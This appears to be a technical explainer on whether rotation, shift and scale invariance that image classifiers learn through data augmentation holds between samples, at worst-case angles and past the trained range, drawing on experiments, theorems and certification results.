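# Does invariance learned through data augmentation extend beyond the augmented range?

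## What does data augmentation teach a network, and what is invariance?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its examples. A developer who wants an image classifier to recognise a handwritten 4 at any tilt can rotate training images of 4s by various angles and keep the label "4" on every copy. Developers can also shift, rescale, mirror or recolour images to train for those changes. The aim is invariance, meaning that the classifier's output does not depend on the change. Augmentation is popular because it works with any network design and usually raises accuracy. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, 2020) trained the same network with and without random flips and crops of its photographs. The network trained with them was more accurate on new photographs, especially when the training set was small.

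Any training run covers only some transformations of some images. A classifier trained on tilts of up to 30 degrees may later be used with a camera mounted at 60 degrees, or on objects that were not rotated during training. Experiments are needed to find out whether the invariance holds in these cases, because the training procedure doesn't guarantee it.

### The training step and its objective

In each step of augmented training, the training program draws a small batch of labelled images. For each image, it draws a random transformation from a distribution chosen by the developer, such as a rotation between -30 and +30 degrees with every angle equally likely. The transformations it can draw make up the augmented range. The program rotates the image and keeps the label, and the network computes a probability for each class. A loss function turns the probability of the correct class into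 a penalty, usually the negative logarithm, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.105 and a probability of 0.3 gives 1.204. The program then changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the batch's average penalty, and repeats the process with new images and angles.

Chen and colleagues proved that these steps minimise, in small random increments, one fixed quantity:

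$$\bar R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}\big[L(f_\theta(g x_i),\, y_i)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ training images and $y_i$ its label, $g$ is a transformation from the chosen distribution $Q$, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss. The proof uses the fact that the gradient for one randomly drawn transformation equals, on average, the gradient of the loss averaged over all of them. *Group-invariant Coresets for Data-efficient Active Learning* (2026) still uses this average.

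The formula averages only over training images and sampled transformations. It therefore has no term for a photograph outside the training set, or for a rotation by 60 degrees if $Q$ stops at 30. The network's behaviour on such inputs could change completely without changing the objective's value.

Even within the augmented range, the loss scores each copy of an image separately against its label. No term compares the output for a rotated image with the output for the upright one. If the network assigns a probability close to 1 to the right class on every copy, the outputs agree as a by-product. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) make this point formally in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, where they distinguish minimising an averaged loss, as augmentation does, from finding a symmetric function. They also proved that minimising the averaged loss gives an exactly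 invariant function when the model is linear, the loss is strictly convex (its graph curves upward everywhere) and the average covers a complete group of transformations. The proof does not carry over to deep networks, because they are not linear and their training objectives are not convex. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) also measured how far two-layer nonlinear networks trained on augmented digits remained from exact invariance, and found that the gap shrank when the training set was larger.

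### Groups, orbits and ranges that have no end

An upright 4 can be rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Any two of these rotations in succession are equivalent to one of the four (270 degrees followed by 180 makes 450, the same as 90). The 0 degree rotation leaves the image unchanged, and each rotation can be undone by one in the set. A set of transformations is a group if it has these properties and if the way one brackets a sequence of steps doesn't change the result. The orbit of the 4 is the set of all images the group can produce from it, in this case four.

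A function $f$ is invariant under the group if $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every transformation $g$ and every input $x$. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes such a function as collapsing the whole orbit to one value. Other tasks need equivariance, $f(gx) = g f(x)$, which means that the output changes in a known way that matches the change in the input. For example, if a network outlines the 4 instead of naming it, the outline should turn with the digit. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the output does not change.

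With quarter turns, a developer can train on all four orientations of every image, so ten thousand images become forty thousand and every orbit is complete. *Data Augmentation* (2026) calls this full augmentation, in contrast to partial augmentation, which uses only a subset of the group. There are infinitely many rotations by arbitrary angles, so in practice training always uses a sample of them, and *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a discretisation error remains.

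Rotation angles form a closed circle, so a developer can sample from all of them with equal probability, and the gaps between samples shrink as training goes on. Sizes and positions have no such limit. A size can always be doubled again, and no probability distribution can treat all scale factors alike, because its total has to be 1. The developer must cut the range off somewhere, for example at half size and double size. Mathematicians call the group of rotations compact and the groups of scalings and shifts non-compact. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) describes how a finite training set occupies a bounded region, and a non-compact transformation can carry an input far outside it.

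There are partial remedies for shifts. *Learning Polynomial Problems with SL(2,ℝ) Equivariance* (2023) notes that centring every input in advance removes them. Another option is cyclic shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so repeated shifts eventually return the original image, but real cameras don't wrap images this way. Scaling has a further problem because shrinking a digital image destroys detail that enlarging it can't restore, so in practice scaling lacks the exact inverses that a group needs.

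Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* that a limited range of rotations is not a group either. Two 20-degree rotations make a 40-degree rotation, which lies outside a 30-degree limit. As a result, a function that is invariant to small rotations at every possible input is invariant to all rotations. Suppose $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every rotation $g$ of up to 30 degrees and every possible input $x$. A 4 that already leans by 30 degrees is a possible input, so rotating it another 30 degrees would also leave the output unchanged, and repeating this step covers the full circle.

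A digit classifier should not be invariant to all rotations, since a 6 upside down is a 9. Augmentation with rotations of up to 30 degrees sets a weaker target, which is to label every copy within 30 degrees of a training image correctly. This target does not specify how the network should label copies rotated further.

### Correct labels, unchanged outputs, unchanged features

People who call a network rotation invariant may mean different things. They may mean that it labels every rotated copy of the 4 correctly, that it gives every copy the same output, down to the probabilities, or that it computes the same internal features for every copy. Features are the numbers that the earlier layers pass to the last ones.

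*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes how invariance in a network's features relates to invariance in its output. If the features do not change, the output cannot change, because the final layers receive the same numbers. But the output can stay the same even when the features change. A network can compute one set of features for an upright 4 and an unrelated set for a sideways 4, and its final layers can still map both to the same answer.

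An unchanged output can still be wrong. A program that answers "4" to every image is perfectly invariant but useless. Similarly, Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random, untrained weights changed their final probabilities less under rotation than trained networks did, including those with invariance built into their architecture rather than learned from examples. This is probably because an untrained network hardly reacts to its input. A low reading on an invariance measure is therefore worth little unless someone has also checked the accuracy.

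The opposite case, good accuracy with little invariance, matters more for augmentation. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained small five-layer networks on handwritten digits in four orientations, leaving out the 9 because it resembles the 6. The augmented networks classified 94.0% of the test digits correctly, nearly matching the 94.6% for networks with built-in invariance.

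The researchers then compared the raw scores before and after rotation. The average squared change was 98.6 for the augmented networks and 0.00 for the built-in ones. They also compared saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the answer, after turning the maps back to a common orientation. The similarity was 0.17, where 1.00 is a perfect match. The augmented networks had apparently learned separate features for separate orientations. The gap was smaller but still clear with cyclic shifts instead of rotations. The augmented networks then had 96.2% accuracy, a score change of 50.8 and a saliency similarity of 0.57. These were fully connected networks, without the convolutions that most image classifiers have, so the exact figures should not be assumed to hold for larger systems. The results do show that correct labels on rotated images can come from very different internal processing.

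Invariance error is how much a network's output changes when the input is transformed, whether or not the predicted label is correct. Experimenters measure it in several ways.

One compares probabilities. If the network gives the upright image the probabilities $p_k$ for the classes $k$, and the rotated image $q_k$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

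The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a network gives an upright 4 probabilities of 0.9 for "4" and 0.1 for "7", and gives a tilted 4 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It predicts the same label for both, but the divergence is 0.23.

A stricter measure uses the logits, the scores that a network computes before it converts them into probabilities. Moskalev and colleagues take half the squared distance, $\tfrac12\|f(x)-f(gx)\|^2$, and average it over images and transformations. This is stricter because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 8 and 6, roughly 0.88 and 0.12, so the divergence is zero but the logit error is 25. The logit error has no natural unit, since it grows with the size of the logits, so a value such as 98.6 is meaningful only when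 compared with another network's value on the same task.

The coarsest measure of invariance, and the easiest to interpret, is the number of images in an orbit that receive the same label as the unrotated one. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) uses this measure. Dividing the count by the size of the orbit gives a share that can be compared between groups. For example, one of the paper's results for single augmented networks on unfamiliar images is 3.41 out of 4, which means that about 85% of each orbit kept its label on average.

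Counting label changes can mislead when two classes are nearly tied, because a tiny change in probability flips the label. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) therefore report both how often the label changes and the average change in the top class's probability. For internal features, *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) uses each activation's variance as the input is transformed, divided by its variance across different images, so a value of zero means exact invariance.

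### Two functions that training cannot tell apart

Take a classifier that has to tell 4s from 7s, and a single image of a 4. Suppose that its probability for "4", when the image leans by $\varphi$ degrees, is 0.9 up to 30 degrees and

$$p(\varphi) = 0.9 - c\,(|\varphi| - 30)$$

from 30 to 60 degrees, where $c$ is one of the weights that training can adjust. Compare the function with $c = 0$ and the function with $c = 0.02$:

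| Tilt | Probability of "4", $c = 0$ | Loss | Probability of "4", $c = 0.02$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 30° | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 60° | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.3 | 1.204 |

With $c = 0.02$, the answer changes to "7" just past 50 degrees. Training with augmentation up to 30 degrees cannot distinguish the two functions, even with more training steps or more tilts from the same range. Both functions also score the same on a test set with those tilts. The derivative of the training loss with respect to $c$ is zero, so $c$ keeps its initial value, which is usually random.

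Real networks have no weights reserved for large angles. The weights that process a tilt of 20 degrees also process one of 60, so behaviour beyond the augmented range is not arbitrary and may be good. But the architecture, starting weights and training method determine that behaviour, because the training data contain no examples beyond the range.

This situation, in which many different functions fit the training data equally well, is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a simulated epidemic. Early case numbers grow at a rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does 0.45 with four days,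 so both pairs fit the early data equally well. In the simulation, parameter pairs with identical fits to the early data gave predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

The same team then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the other chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. The experiment shows that full-sized networks can score almost the same on familiar data and still behave differently on unfamiliar data, as in the toy example, although it tested pixelation rather than rotation and did not measure invariance directly. *Accounting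 for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that such variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another.

Tests can expose differences in behavior that the training loss does not determine. In one kind, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation, the tester checks whether the outputs for an image and its transformed versions agree. The invariance measures above are tests of this kind. They measure invariance only for the images and transformations that the tester chooses.

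### Full invariance, partial invariance and four kinds of extension

Azulay and Weiss, who had found that moving an image by one pixel could change a network's answer, distinguish between full and partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted version. Their example is a classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum, which records how strongly each fineness of detail is present but not where it lies. A partially invariant system gives the same output only for shifts of patterns that were in its training set or resemble them. Their example is a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that compares new inputs with stored training examples. When trained on shifted copies, it handles shifts of the patterns it has stored but is not guaranteed to handle shifts of others. They observe that a network can reach zero training error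 with only partial invariance.

"Resemble" can cover a good deal or very little, and the answer may differ between transformations and images. The invariance of an augmented network might extend beyond its training in four ways:

| Extension | Used in training | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Between the samples | 4s at -30, 0 and +30 degrees | A 4 at 15 degrees |
| Past the range | 4s at all angles from -30 to +30 degrees | A 4 at 60 degrees |
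| To other classes | 4s at many angles, 7s only upright | A 7 at 20 degrees |
| To other kinds of image | Handwritten digits at many angles | A photograph of a shoe at the same angles |

In the example of the 4s and 7s, the 4 is a transformed class and the 7 is an untransformed one. The shoe is an out-of-distribution input, a kind of input that the training data did not contain. A digit classifier has no correct label for a shoe, so the experimenter cannot measure accuracy, only whether the output changes as the shoe rotates.

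## Is the network invariant everywhere inside the trained range?

A network trained with augmentation is not necessarily invariant everywhere inside the trained range. Training minimises the average loss over random transformations, and that average can be low even if the network fails badly on a few of them. Suppose a classifier is trained on tilts from -30 to +30 degrees and misreads each image of a 4 as a 7 only within a one-degree window of that range, which is in a different place for each image. A random tilt falls in the window one time in 60, so accuracy on randomly tilted 4s is 98.3%, but accuracy is zero when each 4 is tested at its own worst tilt.

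Longer training doesn't reliably remove such windows. If each image gets one random tilt per pass through the data, the chance that 100 passes all miss a given one-degree window is $(59/60)^{100}$, or about 19%. Training on nearby tilts may still correct the output inside the window. For a new photograph, the windows disappear only if what the network learned from other images generalizes to it.

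### Searching for the worst rotation and shift

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) compared random and worst-case transformations in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels wide), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 32 pixels wide) and ImageNet (photographs, here 299 pixels wide). They trained the augmented networks on random rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with random shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, and tested over the same range.

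The researchers searched for the worst transformation of each image in three ways. A grid search tested 31 angles, two degrees apart, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, which makes 775 copies of every image. An image counted as correct in this test only if the network labelled all 775 copies correctly. A random search tested ten randomly transformed copies. A gradient search started from a random rotation and shift and changed them in small steps, each in the direction that raised the loss fastest.

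| Images | Training | Accuracy, untransformed | Accuracy, random transformation | Accuracy, worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Augmented | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmented | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Augmented | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |

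(Standard training for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already included random crops, which act as small shifts.)

On digits, augmentation nearly solved the problem. On CIFAR-10, the augmented network was slightly more accurate on randomly transformed images than on untouched ones, but it was not invariant throughout the trained range. Its accuracy fell from 90.0% on untouched images to 58.9% when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every point on the grid of transformations. Because the grid includes the untouched image, this drop means that the network classified 31% of the test images correctly when untouched but incorrectly somewhere inside the trained range. On ImageNet, it did so for 33% of the images, and augmentation had raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points while lowering accuracy on untouched photographs by ten.

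Rotation alone could cause many of these failures. Without shifts, the augmented networks' worst-case accuracy was 76.3% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on ImageNet. Cropped corners did not explain the failures either, since they persisted when the researchers placed each image on a larger black canvas so that nothing left the frame. Worst-case accuracy was then 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.5% on ImageNet.

The angles at which an image was misclassified were often scattered across the range, with correctly classified angles in between. Most images failed at only a small share of the grid points, though a sizeable minority failed at a fifth of them or more. Failures are therefore easy to miss. The gradient search often stopped at a local maximum of the loss, and it gave a worst-case accuracy of 85.9% for the augmented CIFAR-10 network, which was 27 points too high. Testing ten random copies of each image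 gave 79.9%, which was also too high.

A grid can miss failures too, since it skips the angles between its points. In later experiments of the same kind, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) refined the grid to 7,500 transformations and found only slightly more failures. For bigger networks, *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the fixed grid with an adaptive search. The search divides the range of transformations into boxes, tests the centre of each, and keeps subdividing the boxes most likely to contain the worst case.

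The 2017 percentages come from networks of that time, the largest a ResNet-50, and are not failure rates for current models. They are still useful as a warning about test methods, because a test on random transformations gave almost no sign of failures that affected a third of the images.

### Training on the worst copy

One remedy is to train on the transformations that fail. Engstrom and colleagues made ten randomly transformed copies of each training image, computed the loss on all ten, and updated the weights using only the copy with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as ordinary training. Worst-case accuracy rose from 58.9% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.9% to 52.8% on ImageNet. Accuracy on untransformed ImageNet photographs also returned to 76.1%.

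Worst-case accuracy rose further when the network classified several randomly transformed copies of each test image and returned the most common label. The best results were 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues added the term that the ordinary augmentation objective lacks, a comparison between the output for an image and the output for its transformed copy. In one version, the training program minimises

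$$L(f(x'), y) + \lambda\, D_{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)$$

where $x'$ is the transformed copy, $p'$ and $p$ are the network's probabilities for the copy and the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A network that labels both images correctly but with different probabilities now pays for the difference. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer network and the same 775-point grid:

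| Training | Accuracy, untransformed | Accuracy, worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|
| Random copies | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Random copies, with penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Worst of ten copies | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst of ten copies, with penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% |

The penalty on random copies did slightly better than the search for the worst of ten, with a fraction of the computation. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by its score on the test images, which makes the results look a little better than they should, but the penalty helped over a wide range of values of $\lambda$. Raising the number of copies from ten to twenty helped only a little. The best network in the table still failed somewhere in the range on more than a fifth of the images.

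The paper also contains a theorem about worst-case training with unlimited data and a network that can represent every invariant function. Suppose the possible images fall into separate sets, each containing those tilted versions of one image that actually occur. Then every function that minimises the worst-case loss gives a constant output on each set. Intuitively, if the output varies within a set, using the output at one of its images for the whole set cannot increase the worst-case loss, because the loss at that image was already no higher than the worst loss in the set.

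Real training does not fully meet these conditions because the data are finite, the optimiser may not find the minimum, and ten random copies only approximate the worst case. The position of each image within its set is also unknown. If a photographed 4 already leans by 20 degrees, for example, a search of 30 degrees either way includes tilts that never occur. The experiments used this wider search, which gives an upper bound on the loss in the theorem.

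### How many transformations are enough?

A developer with a large group of transformations can train on only some of them. *Data Augmentation*, the 2026 paper that distinguishes full from partial augmentation, proves that a fairly small random subset gives nearly the same average accuracy as the whole group, but that exact invariance can require training on every transformation in the group.

The accuracy theorem concerns projection estimators, which estimate a function as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions. The number of basis functions is the dimension $r$ of the function space, and $r_{\text{inv}}$ is the dimension of the part that the group leaves unchanged. For example, suppose a quantity depends on a point's distance from the centre of an image and on its angle $\theta$. If the estimator multiplies each of three functions of distance by each of 17 functions of angle (a constant,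 and the sines and cosines of $\theta, 2\theta, \dots, 8\theta$), then $r = 51$. If the group consists of the 360 rotations by whole degrees, only the constant function of angle is unchanged by all of them, so $r_{\text{inv}} = 3$.

With $n$ training examples and a random set $S$ of transformations, the expected squared error, measured from the best invariant function in the space, is at most a constant times

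$$\frac{r_{\text{inv}}}{n} + \frac{r}{n|S|}$$

The first term remains even with the whole group, and the second comes from using only a subset. They are equal when $|S| = r/r_{\text{inv}}$, which is 17 in the example. With 1,000 training examples, and ignoring the constant, the bound is 0.054 for a single random rotation, 0.006 for 17 and 0.003 for all 360, so going from 17 rotations to 360 at most halves it. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the group, so the result also covers infinite groups such as rotations by any angle. Reusing one randomly drawn set for every target function increases the number of transformations needed by a logarithmic factor.

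The proof relies on a projection estimator being linear in its data. The estimator computes each weight as an average over the training examples, so fitting it to two equally large datasets together gives the average of the two separate fits. Training on rotated copies is therefore the same as fitting once and averaging the fitted function over the rotations. This averaging doesn't change the invariant part of the function. The other parts, such as the cosine of $\theta$, vary with the rotation and partly cancel. With random rotations, their average squared size shrinks in proportion to $1/|S|$.

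Averaging over only some of a group's transformations can reduce a function's variation without making it exactly invariant. For example, a function might be 1 for an upright 4 and 0 for its other three quarter-turn orientations. Averaging over all four turns gives 1/4 at every orientation. If the developer leaves out one turn, the average is 1/3 at three orientations and 0 at the fourth. The theorem generalises this to every finite group. If the function space contains all the patterns of change that the group can produce, averaging over any smaller subset with equal weights leaves some function that is not invariant.

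The number of rotations needed for exact invariance depends on how rich the set of basis functions is. In the example with 51 basis functions, nine rotations spaced 40 degrees apart are enough, because the sines and cosines up to $8\theta$ all average to zero over them. The cosine of $9\theta$ would not, since it repeats every 40 degrees and has the same value at all nine rotations. An estimator that included it could remain sensitive to rotation however much data it had.

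*The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman, 2026) compared random rotations with sets chosen in this way. The researchers used least squares to fit polynomials to the energy of three particles on a circle or a sphere. This energy should not change when all three particles rotate together. They measured the symmetry error, which is the distance between the fitted function and its average over all rotations. With $T$ random rotations, the error falls only about as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rotations. This agrees with the $1/|S|$ above, which describes squared error.

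A well-chosen set of rotations made the symmetry error exactly zero, but only once the set was large enough for the polynomial's degree. In the two-dimensional tests, smaller chosen sets brought no meaningful improvement. In three dimensions, the number of rotations required grows at least as fast as the cube of the degree. The sets that Klintebäck and colleagues list have 43 rotations for degree 4, 960 for degree 14 and 207,576 for degree 51. They were concerned with physical simulation, which can tolerate far less asymmetry than a photo classifier can, because a slightly asymmetric energy function stops conserving angular momentum and the error typically grows exponentially over time.

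None of these results directly describes a deep network. A deep network learns its own features instead of weighting fixed ones, so it has no obvious $r$ or $r_{\text{inv}}$ for calculating how many rotations are enough. Training it on two datasets together does not give the average of two networks trained separately, so augmentation is not equivalent to averaging the output. The negative theorem also leaves open whether a deep network could become exactly invariant after training on a subset. Even for the estimators it covers, the accuracy theorem bounds only the average error over inputs, which can be small while the error on a particular image at a particular angle is large.

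### Proving that no angle in an interval fails

A search can find failures but cannot rule them out at angles it did not test. Geometric certification rules them out by proof, for one image across a continuous interval of transformations. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast version developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA.

As an image rotates, the brightness of each pixel in the frame follows a curve. The computer cannot list every image along the way, so it encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines. To find the lower line, it calculates the brightness at a few sample angles and fits a line that lies below those values. The curve might still dip below the line between the samples. To allow for this, the program computes a Lipschitz constant $\mathcal{L}$, a limit on how fast the gap $r(\theta)$ between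 curve and line can change per degree. It then divides the interval, of width $w$, into $N$ equal pieces with midpoints $m_i$. No angle is further than $w/2N$ from a midpoint, so

$$\min_\theta r(\theta) \;\ge\; \min_i r(m_i) - \frac{\mathcal{L}\,w}{2N}$$

Suppose the interval is one degree wide and split into ten pieces, and the gap changes by at most 0.2 per degree on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the smallest gap at a midpoint is -0.003, the gap cannot be below -0.003 - 0.2 × 0.05 = -0.013 anywhere in the interval. The program lowers the line by 0.013, which puts it below the curve at every angle. The upper line works the same way.

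A verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output, then carries the pixel bounds through the network layer by layer. This gives a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on the score of each other class. If the lower bound is above all the upper bounds, the network gives the right label at every angle in the interval. For a wide range such as -30 to +30 degrees, the verifier splits the range into small intervals and certifies each one.

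A proof can fail even when the network makes no mistakes, because the space between the lines also contains images that no rotation produces, and the verifier has to allow for them. Narrower intervals include fewer of these images. On the same digit network, Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of images with six-degree intervals and 98% with one-degree intervals.

They tested 100 images from each of three collections. The third is TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with photographs 64 pixels wide:

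| Images | Certified range | Correct when upright | Certified over the whole range | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 98% | 98% | 0.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 74% | 65% | 1.9 s |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | 59% | 18% | 3.7 s |

For the 98 digits, the answer is yes, because the network labels each of them correctly at every angle from -30 to +30 degrees. However, the digit network has only four layers, and the CIFAR-10 network has five. The certified range shrinks as the images get larger, and on TinyImageNet most of the correctly classified photographs remain uncertified even within five degrees. Training a network specifically for certification doesn't easily solve this. One such network for TinyImageNet had 13% of its images certified over the same range, but it classified only 26% correctly.

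*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended certification to camera movements, for flat objects such as traffic signs and runways. When the camera rolled by up to five degrees, which rotates the picture in its own plane, 61% of MNIST images, 69% of CIFAR-10 images and no traffic signs were certified. Many traffic-sign proofs ran out of time, so the zero does not mean that the network misread every sign. When the camera turned to the side, the certified share of MNIST images fell from 76% at one degree to 25% at five and zero at ten.

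These figures look much worse than 98% over ±30 degrees, but the networks differ, and Durand and colleagues did not split wide ranges into many small intervals, which they name as the usual remedy. Their test closest to a real application used a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. It had not been trained for robustness, and only 1% of its test images could be certified against one-degree rotations.

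Each certificate applies to a single image. Proofs for 98 digits do not extend to a new digit, and the certified share of a test set is only a statistical estimate of the share of future images that could be certified. A system could run the certifier on each new image, but at 0.4 seconds for a small digit, it would be too slow to keep up with a video camera. Without the true label, it could also prove only that the network's answer stays the same under rotation, not that the answer is correct.

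## Does the invariance continue past the largest trained rotation, shift or scale?

The invariance usually does not extend beyond the augmented range. In most experiments, accuracy drops soon after a transformation leaves that range, although the size of the drop varies a lot and a few networks do extrapolate.

### Large rotations as chains of small ones

A network that was exactly invariant to 30-degree rotations on every input would also be invariant to 60-degree rotations, because a 60-degree rotation is two 30-degree rotations in a row. If the output is the same at 0 and 30 degrees but different at 60, then rotating the already tilted image by another 30 degrees changed the output. Failure past the trained range therefore shows that the invariance within the range does not hold for every input.

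Real networks are only approximately invariant, and the errors add up along the chain. For a network $f$, an image $x$ and a small rotation $g$, the total change after $k$ steps is at most the sum of the changes at each step:

$$\|f(g^k x)-f(x)\| \le \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\|f(g^{j+1}x)-f(g^{j}x)\|$$

Suppose that turning a 4 by 10 degrees changes its probability by at most 0.02, whatever its starting tilt. Then six steps change the probability by at most 0.12, and the 18 steps to an upside-down 4 by at most 0.36. A probability of 0.9 could fall to 0.54, so a small bound on each step gives only a weak guarantee far from the start. In the earlier example with $c = 0.02$, the three steps up to 30 degrees changed nothing, and each of the next three lowered the probability by 0.2. A test inside the augmented range measures only the first three of these changes.

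*LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) proves a related bound on the loss. If the loss changes by at most a constant times the change in the output, then the average loss on rotated images exceeds the average loss on the originals by at most that constant times the average invariance error. Applying the bound at 60 degrees requires the invariance error at 60 degrees. Chaining the two 30-degree steps provides it only if someone has also measured the second step, on images already rotated by 30 degrees.

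Networks can also be trained on a chain of repeated transformations. In *Learning Canonical Transformations*, Dulberg and Cohen (2020) trained networks to draw a polygon rotated by 7.2 degrees, which tests equivariance rather than invariance. For some networks, they fed each output back in as the next input, for up to nine steps, before computing the error. They then applied the networks 50 times in a row to complete a full circle. The best network had trained on chains of up to nine steps, or about 65 degrees, with new random polygons in every batch. Longer training chains made the first step slightly less accurate but made later errors much smaller.

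The rotation networks, however, failed on very different shapes and on larger image grids. With enough variety in the training shapes, networks that learned to shift polygons by two pixels could also shift hollow shapes several times larger than any in training, on a grid eight times as wide. Dulberg and Cohen suggest that shifting generalized better because convolution already treats all positions alike, and the architecture has no equivalent for angles.

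### Cropping and lost detail

The chain argument holds only if repeating a transformation preserves the content of the image. Suppose a network were exactly invariant to one-pixel shifts to the right on every possible 28-pixel-wide image, with a black column filling the gap on the left. After 28 shifts, any image is completely black, so the network would have to give a 4 and a 7 the same output as a black square. The same problem arises with repeated halving in size, once both digits have shrunk to the same grey dot, and with repeated brightening by a fixed amount, once every pixel is white.

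A useful classifier therefore cannot be invariant to these changes on every input. Failure at a large shift or scale is a fault only if the object is still in the frame and detailed enough to recognise. Rotation removes less of the image, since only the corners leave the frame. But unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, the computer has to estimate each new pixel from its neighbours, which blurs the image slightly, so two 30-degree rotations give a slightly different picture from one 60-degree rotation.

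### Shifting a photograph by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss measured how often the smallest possible step, a single pixel, changes a classifier's label. They took six standard ImageNet classifiers, whose developers had trained them on random crops, and tested them on 1,000 random photographs from outside the training set. They made pairs of nearly identical images in four ways:

- They cut a random square from the photograph, as in training, resized it to fill the network's frame (typically 224 pixels wide), and moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
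- They shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black frame, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the surroundings with colours blended from the photograph.
- They left the small photograph in place on the black frame and made it one pixel larger.

For some networks and methods, the label changed for almost 30% of the photographs, although people cannot see the difference between the two images in a pair. The table gives the share of labels that changed in the first two tests. Keras and PyTorch are software libraries that supply trained networks.

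| Network | Photograph fills the frame | Small photograph on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 7% | 19% |

Near ties between two classes cannot explain all of this. In the black-frame test, the top class's probability changed by 0.093 on average for the Keras version of ResNet-50. Unlike Engstrom and colleagues in their worst-case tests, the researchers also did not search for a shift that the network handles badly.

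A one-pixel shift is well inside the range that random crops cover, but the smaller photographs in this test were outside the training range for size. Training crops enlarge part of a photograph to fill the frame, so the networks had rarely received a whole scene shrunk into a small part of it. When Azulay and Weiss varied the size, a one-pixel shift changed the label about 10% of the time for photographs close to 220 pixels wide. For the more modern networks, this rose to about 30% near 100 pixels. A small step in the chain was therefore more likely to change the label when the starting image was unlike those seen in training.

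The black border could have caused some of these failures, so the researchers also tested ordinary crops without it. They measured how typical each crop was by comparing its features in a late layer of ResNet-50 with those of the ten most similar training images. The label almost never changed for the most typical photographs, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, with similar rates in all three networks tested.

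Photographers' habits make many ordinary scenes atypical in ImageNet. For example, nearly all its photographs of Tibetan terriers are close-ups with the face in the centre, so a photograph of one in the distance is atypical. Atypical photographs also tend to get less confident predictions, which are easier to change, but typicality predicted the failures better than confidence did.

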